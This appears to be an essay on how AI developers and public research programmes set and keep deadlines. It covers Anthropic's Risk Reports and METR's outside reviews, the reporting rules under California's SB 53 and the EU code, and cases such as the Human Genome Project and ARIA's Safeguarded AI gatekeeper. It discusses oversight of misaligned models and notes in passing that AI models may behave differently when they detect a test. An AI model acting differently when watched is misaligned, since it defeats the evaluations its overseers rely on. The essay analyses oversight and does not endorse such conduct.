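Whether the figure was above or below two also mattered to Anthropic. Its policy requires full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model over this threshold and has significant redactions. A company just below the threshold can choose whether to be reviewed. Karnofsky described a similar pressure to stay below a line under the old policy, where crossing one meant a pause. In this case Anthropic had given METR access anyway, which counts against the cynical reading that it wanted to avoid review.

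Five days after METR's review, Anthropic changed its position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment to Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, as saying that Anthropic had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. METR may not have caused the change, because an earlier amendment had said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. The announcement appeared in a prospectus, where misleading investors is illegal, whereas the Risk Report is voluntary.

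### When the law sets the date

Voluntary frameworks later became a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the EU, as Williams and Freund point out. California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million a year. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. These are the main reporting duties for the most capable models:

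| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published, reviewed every year; important changes published with reasons within 30 days | Sent to the EU's AI Office within five business days of being finalised; assessed every year |
| New model | Public report by the day of release | Report to the AI Office by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
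| Recurring report | Summary of risks from internal use, sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Updated report on the most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions |
| Serious incident | Report to the same office within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
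| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Most of these dates depend on events. A developer that releases nothing new doesn't have to write a release report, and one that wants more time to write a report can delay the release. This is a sensible design, because a late report delays the product instead of lowering the quality of the report. The recurring duty in California is less strict than it looks, since the developer may propose its own schedule.

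For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. But California can also fine a developer for breaking its own published framework or for making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt, and this exemption would probably cover the sentence about a factor of two.

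The first evidence on punctuality is encouraging. Anthropic published a framework for SB 53 in December 2025, before the law took effect, and xAI's is dated December 31, a day before the deadline. Seven months earlier, xAI had missed its own deadline without comment. Two companies are too few to show that the law made much difference, and by December xAI had a framework to adapt, but the contrast is what you would expect if penalties matter.

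The early dispute under SB 53 was about what a company's safety framework required. In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework seemed to require for a model so good at hacking. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required them only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods. A regulator can tell whether a document is late by checking the date, but to settle a dispute like this one it has to interpret what the company wrote.

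Companies that can be fined for breaking their safety frameworks have a reason to write less in them. Anthropic keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it can revise without asking a regulator. It has a good reason to, since the laws define catastrophic risk differently from its policy. But the threat of fines will also tempt developers to put their ambitious plans in some other document.

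There is less evidence from Europe. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2, 2026. Developers send their reports to the AI Office and must publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce the risks, so outsiders can't count how many reports arrived on time. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

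### Keeping the date and little else

A company can meet every reporting date and still tell people very little. It has several ways of doing so:

- It can publish something thin. The draft from xAI was a document about safety, and it was there in time for the Paris summit. A list of required contents helps, such as the one in Anthropic's policy, which calls for evidence on each model, the safeguards in place and the company's reasons for going ahead.
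- It can black out the important parts. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the group disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".
- It can mark its own work leniently. In both reports, the Anthropic staff who judged how far AI was automating research worked for the company whose plans depended on the answer.

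Redaction is the most awkward of these, because the company may have a good reason for it. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it would add to the danger that the report is about. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check, and METR said that they left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the study at all. He also suggested that Congress demand the full version. A confidential report to a government office, as in California and the EU, is a milder way to achieve the same thing.

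Outside review helps with all three, as METR's work shows. Its staff could compare the private report with the public one, and they found uncertainty in the private report that was missing from the public one. They could also test other explanations for the faster progress, and they ruled out the possibility that Anthropic had merely increased its training compute more quickly. Even an expert could not have done either by reading the August report.

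A review's value depends on its terms. METR's first review of the August report, published on October 20, covered the risk from misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call it "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it didn't remove anything. For the November study, METR also had internal data and interviews, and could say where redactions affected its findings. But it did not try out the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

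Reviews also arrive late. The three appeared roughly ten, ten and twelve weeks after the reports they examined. With progress at twice its old rate, twelve weeks now brings as much progress as nearly six months did before, and by November Anthropic was about to release newer models. For reviews its policy requires, Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report. It hopes eventually to have these reviews finished before its board sees the report, which would be much better because the board could then act on their findings.

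It isn't clear when that compulsory process will start. Anthropic says that it has met the acceleration threshold as a company, but it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model at the time, had not. The rule refers to models that cross the threshold, so under a literal reading, a redacted report covering only Mythos 5.2 and weaker models might not need an outside reviewer. One more sentence in the policy would remove the doubt, though it may never matter, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside reviewer anyway and METR now has continuing access to the company.

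### What reporting costs

Defenders of undated pledges can fairly say that writing reports takes time from the research they describe. Anthropic has not published how many hours its 186 pages took. The best available figure is for the outside work by METR, which used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about 28 weeks of one person's time, and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. A study of that size twice a year would occupy slightly more than one full-time person at METR. If every interview took two hours, the interviews took about 30 hours on Anthropic's side, in addition to the time spent collecting the data and deciding on redactions.

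Writing the report must take far more work than that. If it takes ten people a month of full-time work, twice a year, the total is 20 months of work a year, or fewer than two full-time jobs at a company with thousands of employees. The objection is stronger if the ten are the company's best alignment researchers, because they are hard to replace and each would spend two months a year on the report. It is also stronger for a small developer, which is a good reason for SB 53 to reserve its heavier duties for companies with large revenues.

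A tight schedule can also damage the reports, as it did Anthropic's three-monthly evaluations. The survey of 16 people looks rushed. The company now has a three-month window for Risk Reports, so it can wait for a better survey without breaking its promise.

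## How public research programmes have set dates

Governments fund a lot of research whose results nobody can predict, and they often want to know when it will produce something. Public programmes therefore have a longer record of dated goals than AI developers do. Of two American programmes, the Human Genome Project finished more than two years early, but a plan to prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's disease by 2025 led only to drugs that slow it modestly.

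### Fifteen years for the human genome

The genome project aimed to map human DNA and read all three billion of its chemical letters, or bases. According to the NIH and U.S. Department of Energy's *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), this would take about 15 years at about $200 million a year. (The NIH, or National Institutes of Health, fund much of America's medical research.) The agencies also set targets for the first five years, to September 1995. These included:

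- a genetic map with markers 2 to 5 centimorgans apart (markers one centimorgan apart become separated about 1% of the time when a parent passes on DNA);
- a physical map with a marker roughly every 100,000 bases, or about 30,000 in all;
- methods that could sequence DNA, meaning read its bases in order, for 50 cents a base;
- 10 million bases of human sequence, or about 0.3% of the genome;
- about 600 research trainees a year by the fifth year.

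The planners were more cautious about the full sequence. In the late 1980s the longest continuous stretch of human DNA anyone had read was 67,000 bases, and the genome is about 45,000 times as long. They left the full sequence to a later phase, which would begin only if researchers could bring the cost down to a reasonable level. Even at 50 cents a base, reading every base once would cost $1.5 billion, half the project's budget.

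The U.S. Department of Energy's *Research Goals* compares the project's goals, some of them from later plans, with the results:

| Work | Goal | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic map | Markers 2–5 centimorgans apart | 1 centimorgan apart | September 1994 |
| Physical map | 30,000 markers | 52,000 markers | October 1998 |
| Sequencing capacity | 500 million bases a year at under $0.25 each | Over 1,400 million at under $0.09 | November 2002 |
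| Human sequence | 95% of the part containing genes, at 99.99% accuracy | 99% | April 2003 |

The genetic map was a year early. The physical map is dated three years after the first plan was due to end, although researchers may have passed 30,000 markers sooner. In 1993 the agencies replaced the first plan because some of the work was going faster than expected, even though they had less money than planned. Budget figures from the U.S. Department of Energy total $658 million for 1991 to 1994, compared with about $800 million in the plan.

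The Human Genome Project was due to finish by the end of 2005 and was completed in 2003. The National Human Genome Research Institute's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) put the cost at $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, compared with the $3 billion forecast to Congress.

Genetic mapping could have a schedule because its methods already worked. The scientists consulted in the late 1980s agreed that existing technology was good enough for a detailed map. Laboratories could divide the work by chromosome and count their markers. A partial map was useful, whereas many safety results depend on every piece succeeding.

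The definition of "finished" also helped, because it allowed for gaps in regions that nobody could read reliably with the technology of the time. The sequence still had nearly 400 of these gaps in 2003, and scientists published the first truly complete human genome only in 2022. The planners had also set no date for medical benefits. They wrote that the project would help people understand and "eventually treat" genetic diseases.

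The project also made a funding promise that was better designed than OpenAI's computing pledge. The two agencies each set aside 3 to 5% of their genome budgets to study the ethical, legal and social effects of the research. Because this was a share of each year's budget, the amount grew with the project. At 3%, it would have risen from about $4 million in 1991 to $13 million in 2003.

### Alzheimer's disease by 2025

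The US health department (HHS) published its *National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease* in 2012. The plan set a date for the medical benefit itself, as its first goal was to prevent and effectively treat the disease by 2025. Existing drugs only eased some symptoms for a while. When the draft goals came out, Neergaard (2012) reported in *US wants effective Alzheimer's treatment by 2025* that the government had not explained how it would fund the research needed to meet the date.

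The goal also did not define "effectively" or include any interim test. In January 2013, Petersen and Vradenburg (2013) and other government advisers asked for explicit milestones before 2025. One recommendation, published by HHS, was to have a treatment available by 2020 that significantly altered the disease or relieved its symptoms much more than existing treatments did. They added that these dates should not favour drug development over basic research.

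No such drug was on the market by the end of 2020. By 2025, US regulators had fully approved two drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, that slow the disease in its early stages. Both clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In lecanemab's main trial, people taking the drug got worse by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale over 18 months, 27% less than the 1.66 points for people taking a placebo. About one in eight of those taking the drug had swelling in the brain, usually without symptoms. Officials could call this effective treatment because the plan had not said how much slowing would count. They could not claim success on prevention, because nobody had shown that any drug prevents the disease.

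The 2025 target seems to have done more to increase funding for Alzheimer's research than to advance the science. In 2014 Congress told the NIH to estimate each year, until 2025, how much money it would need to reach the goal. Annual NIH spending on the disease rose from about $450 million in 2011 to about $3.8 billion in 2024, although the later figure also covers related dementias. Spending would probably have risen anyway, because patients' groups had been campaigning hard and the population was ageing. But the target date gave Congress a reason to ask for a yearly estimate, which campaigners could compare with the actual budget.

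Most of this money came too late to produce the drugs that arrived by 2025, because a new drug often takes more than ten years to develop. Lecanemab was already in early human trials when the government set its goal. Unlike the genome planners, who assumed a budget and worked out what it could buy, the Alzheimer's planners chose a date years before the money came. The goal was honest as an ambition, but the government should have published the odds of meeting it.

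### Annual targets and expert review

The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 required every US federal agency to write a strategic plan covering at least five years, turn it into annual performance goals, and report each year on the results. These requirements suit an agency that issues passports, but they are awkward for one that funds basic research, because the practical value of that research may take decades to appear. The Global Positioning System, for example, grew out of atomic physics research done some 50 years earlier, when no physicist could have set satellite navigation as an annual goal.

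The National Academies' *Evaluating Federal Research Programs* (1999) offered a way to apply the law to research. The academies, which advise the government on science, recommended that agencies ask panels of experts to review three things:

- **Quality.** Is the research good?
- **Relevance.** Does it bear on the agency's mission?
- **Leadership.** Is it at the international forefront of the field?

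The academies thought agencies should match the measure to the research. An agency developing a better battery can set yearly milestones for its capacity and cost, but one studying why materials conduct electricity can't honestly predict next year's discoveries. It can instead have experts review the work regularly. If it has to promise discoveries, its managers will prefer projects whose results they already more or less know. In 2001 the academies published a follow-up on how five research agencies were applying the law, and again found expert review the best method.

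This answer supports the critics of undated pledges on reporting and the defenders on results. A frontier developer could have its alignment research reviewed every year without predicting any findings. But the method would be harder to apply to AI safety than to most sciences, because independent reviewers are scarce, as Karnofsky pointed out, and experts tend to follow the same fashions. In early 2024 a panel might well have rated work on sparse autoencoders highly on all three criteria, a year before DeepMind's team found that simpler tools worked better.

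Leadership is also a weaker standard for safety than for physics. A government can be fairly satisfied if its country's physicists are the best in the world, but a developer could have the world's best alignment team and still have no method that works on its newest model. So reviewers would also need to ask whether the research is enough for the systems the developer plans to build, which the academies' three criteria don't cover.

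### Longer grants and riskier research

Frequent reviews can also do harm. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares two ways of funding biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, funds people instead of projects. It appoints them for about five years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. Standard NIH grants, as the paper describes them, have short review cycles, deliverables fixed in advance and renewal rules that are "unforgiving of failure".

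The economists followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and tracked their work to 2006. For comparison, they used 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards and mostly relied on NIH funding. They gave more weight to the comparison scientists whose records most resembled the HHMI group's, then compared how each group's output changed over time.

HHMI funding raised the number of papers by about 39% and roughly doubled the number among the most cited 1% in their field. The HHMI scientists also published about a third more papers that did worse than any of their earlier work. They explored new topics more often, so the extra failures seem to have come from taking bigger risks.

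The study of HHMI scientists is good evidence that short deadlines and fixed deliverables can discourage ambitious science. But HHMI also gave its scientists more money and prestige, and the study can't separate their effects from that of a longer horizon. The institute's judges may also have spotted talent that didn't show in publication records. The sample was small and consisted of exceptional biologists, who may use freedom better than most people would.

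HHMI's scientists had a deadline, because the institute reviewed them after about five years and could end their funding, but their resources were secure until then. OpenAI's Superalignment team had nearly the opposite arrangement, with a four-year outcome goal and a computing budget that managers reassessed every quarter. A developer could copy HHMI by guaranteeing the budget for several years and judging the research at the end. However, a five-year grant made in December 2021 would be ending only now, and frontier models have since gone from writing short passages of text to running research projects. Alignment researchers might have spent the last years of such a grant studying models that no longer mattered.

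### How far people miss their own dates

People also set dates too early for work they understand well, a tendency psychologists call the planning fallacy. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked 37 university students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students expected to need 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it possibly could, but they took 56. Only about 30% finished by the date they had thought most likely.

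Predictions were still too optimistic when people attached a confidence level to them. In related work, the three psychologists asked students for dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure to finish an academic project. Only 13%, 19% and 45% finished by those dates. If a developer's staff were this overconfident, they would be more likely to miss than meet a roadmap goal they called almost certain. Anthropic has done much better so far, but on only two modest goals.

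The students knew how often they had been late, but they set that experience aside and imagined how the current project would go. When the psychologists had people connect their past delays to the current task, the optimism largely disappeared.

A safety team can do this with a list of its own projects. Suppose its last ten took 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 2.0, 2.4 and 3.0 times as long as planned, and it now expects a new experiment to take six months. Eight of the ten took no more than twice the planned time, so the team would need to allow 12 months to be about 80% sure of keeping its promise.

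Missed dates are thus weak evidence that a science is unsettled, since the students missed theirs despite knowing what a thesis was and how to write one. But the remedy works only if the team has done something similar before, so it is more useful for audits and experiments than for a first attempt at aligning a system smarter than its designers. The argument from an unsettled science still holds for that first attempt.

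### Safeguarded AI

One public programme has set dates for AI safety research. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, started Safeguarded AI in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within limits it had been proved to respect.

It would work in four steps. Human experts, helped by AI, would write a mathematical model of a real system such as an electricity grid. They would then specify what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the controller must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been fine if it had done nothing. Next, a powerful AI would search for a proof that the controller stays within this limit. Finally, a small program, simple enough for people to trust, would check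 the proof. Unlike ordinary tests, which cover only the situations that testers try, a proof would cover every situation in the model, though it could still fail if the model left out something important.

By the end of the programme, ARIA wanted a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow field where full use of the technology would be worth billions of pounds. It set dates more loosely or tightly depending on the kind of work:

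- **Theory.** Researchers could switch problems every quarter, or even every month. ARIA would judge them largely by how much they built on one another's work.
- **Software.** In ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals, the agency offered £14.2 million for projects of 27 to 30 months. Teams would report quarterly, and after 12 months ARIA would decide whether each should continue.
- **Machine learning.** One organisation would get £18 million to adapt frontier models to the task during 2026 and 2027. ARIA warned that it might choose nobody.
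- **Applications.** ARIA would choose two to four fields by July 2026, and teams would deliver usable products or real trials by the end of 2027.

This resembles the National Academies' advice. The theorists would face frequent review with no promised discoveries, while the people building products had delivery dates.

ARIA also asked applicants for the £18 million to name a measure for each technical objective and predict how it would change over two years. They had to account for improvements from general progress in AI as well as from their own work.

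### What ARIA changed

ARIA never awarded the £18 million. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published in November 2025, Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he had expected. A specialist team would spend two years developing abilities that ordinary models would probably soon have anyway. He already thought ARIA was more likely than not to reject every applicant, and when a colleague suggested stopping at once, he agreed.

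The agency then cancelled the second stage of its applications work, for which ARIA (2024) had planned £8.4 million. The two cancelled stages totalled £26.4 million, about 45% of the programme's budget. The agency explained on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI than an open chat service. It said this plan had assumed that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, which turned out to be wrong.

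Ammann, who had taken over from Dalrymple as director, revised the plan in May 2026 (*Safeguarded AI*, 2026). She moved the £18 million to the software tools. She also judged that countries were now less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is still due to end in late 2027.

Formal proof, the method behind the gatekeeper, used to be far too slow for most software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects, cites seL4, the core of a secure operating system. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. AI can now do much of this work, and ARIA doesn't know how much more AI will be able to do by next year.

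ARIA sets fixed dates but no fixed list of results, so the targets can change as AI improves. Each team will work in eight-week cycles. It will spend six weeks building a component and proving it secure, then an independent team will attack the component for a week. In the last week, everyone will review the results and the team will pick a new target. The risk is that teams will pick easy targets, although ARIA has to approve each one and the attackers may embarrass a team whose proof covers too little.

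The first teams in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme were supposed to start on September 1, 2026. When ARIA updated the programme page in mid-November, it still planned to announce the successful applicants "in the coming months". The teams may have started unannounced, so outsiders can't yet tell whether ARIA kept to the date.

ARIA was probably right to cancel the machine-learning award, since there is little point in paying £18 million for something that is about to become cheap. But it had set aside £1 million for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing proposals for the award. Under its 2025 timetable, the winner would also have approved the software teams' requirements in May 2026 and taken over their code in 2027. After the cancellation, somebody else had to do both jobs.

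ARIA has kept its final date but replaced most of what it first planned to deliver by then. A proven firewall, one of Dalrymple's ideas for the new programme, would be valuable, but it wouldn't show that a gatekeeper can run a power grid safely. Anyone assessing the programme in 2027 should compare the results with the 2024 plan as well as the 2026 one. ARIA makes this fairly easy by keeping the original plan online and explaining its changes.

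ARIA's schedule failed because a related technology advanced too quickly. None of these changes happened because the mathematics turned out to be too hard. People who defend undated research usually worry that a discovery will come later than promised, but rapid progress elsewhere can also make a good plan obsolete, even if every team is on time.

### Where the comparisons fail

Public funders' dates are easier to trust than those of AI companies. ARIA has no product to release, so it gains little by pretending that a project has succeeded or by quietly dropping one. A frontier developer both funds and carries out its own safety research, and it earns money sooner if it concludes that a model is safe.

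The Human Genome Project was also easier to schedule than AI safety research because its object of study was stable. DNA's sequence doesn't change when somebody reads it, so two laboratories can check each other's work. AI models may behave differently when they detect a test, and methods that worked on one generation of models may fail on the next.

These cases are also famous, so they can't show how often dated research programmes succeed. Genome mapping may be unusually easy to schedule, and Alzheimer's disease may be unusually hard to treat.

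AI safety research differs from most sciences mainly in that another technology may arrive before it is finished. A five-year delay to the genome project would have slowed medicine, but the genome would still have been there to read. Delays in Alzheimer's research are much worse, because people suffer and die in the meantime, but they don't make the disease more dangerous or harder to study. If alignment research is late, developers may already have released the systems it was supposed to make safe.

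In 1998 a rival company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the human genome within three years, and the public genome project brought forward its own dates. Competition probably helped. But Celera was trying to produce the same thing as the public project, and the main danger if it won was that scientists would have to pay for the data. By contrast, an AI developer that builds very capable systems first doesn't thereby solve alignment for everyone else.

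Suppose alignment researchers are equally likely to succeed at any time between two and six years from now, and dangerous systems arrive in three years. The chance that the research is ready in time is 25%. That chance would double to 50% if more staff and computing power brought the whole range forward by a year, or if the systems arrived a year later.

Dalrymple's original plan took this race into account. He hoped to persuade rival developers and governments that a safe route to very capable AI would take less than 15 years and be profitable enough along the way for them to choose it together. Two years later, Ammann no longer expected them to agree in time. Progress in AI may still speed up safety research, and ARIA is counting on this for its proofs. But that would help only if the research speeds up more than the arrival of dangerous systems. In the example, if AI halved both times,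 researchers would finish in one to three years, dangerous systems would arrive in one and a half years, and the chance of being ready would still be 25%.
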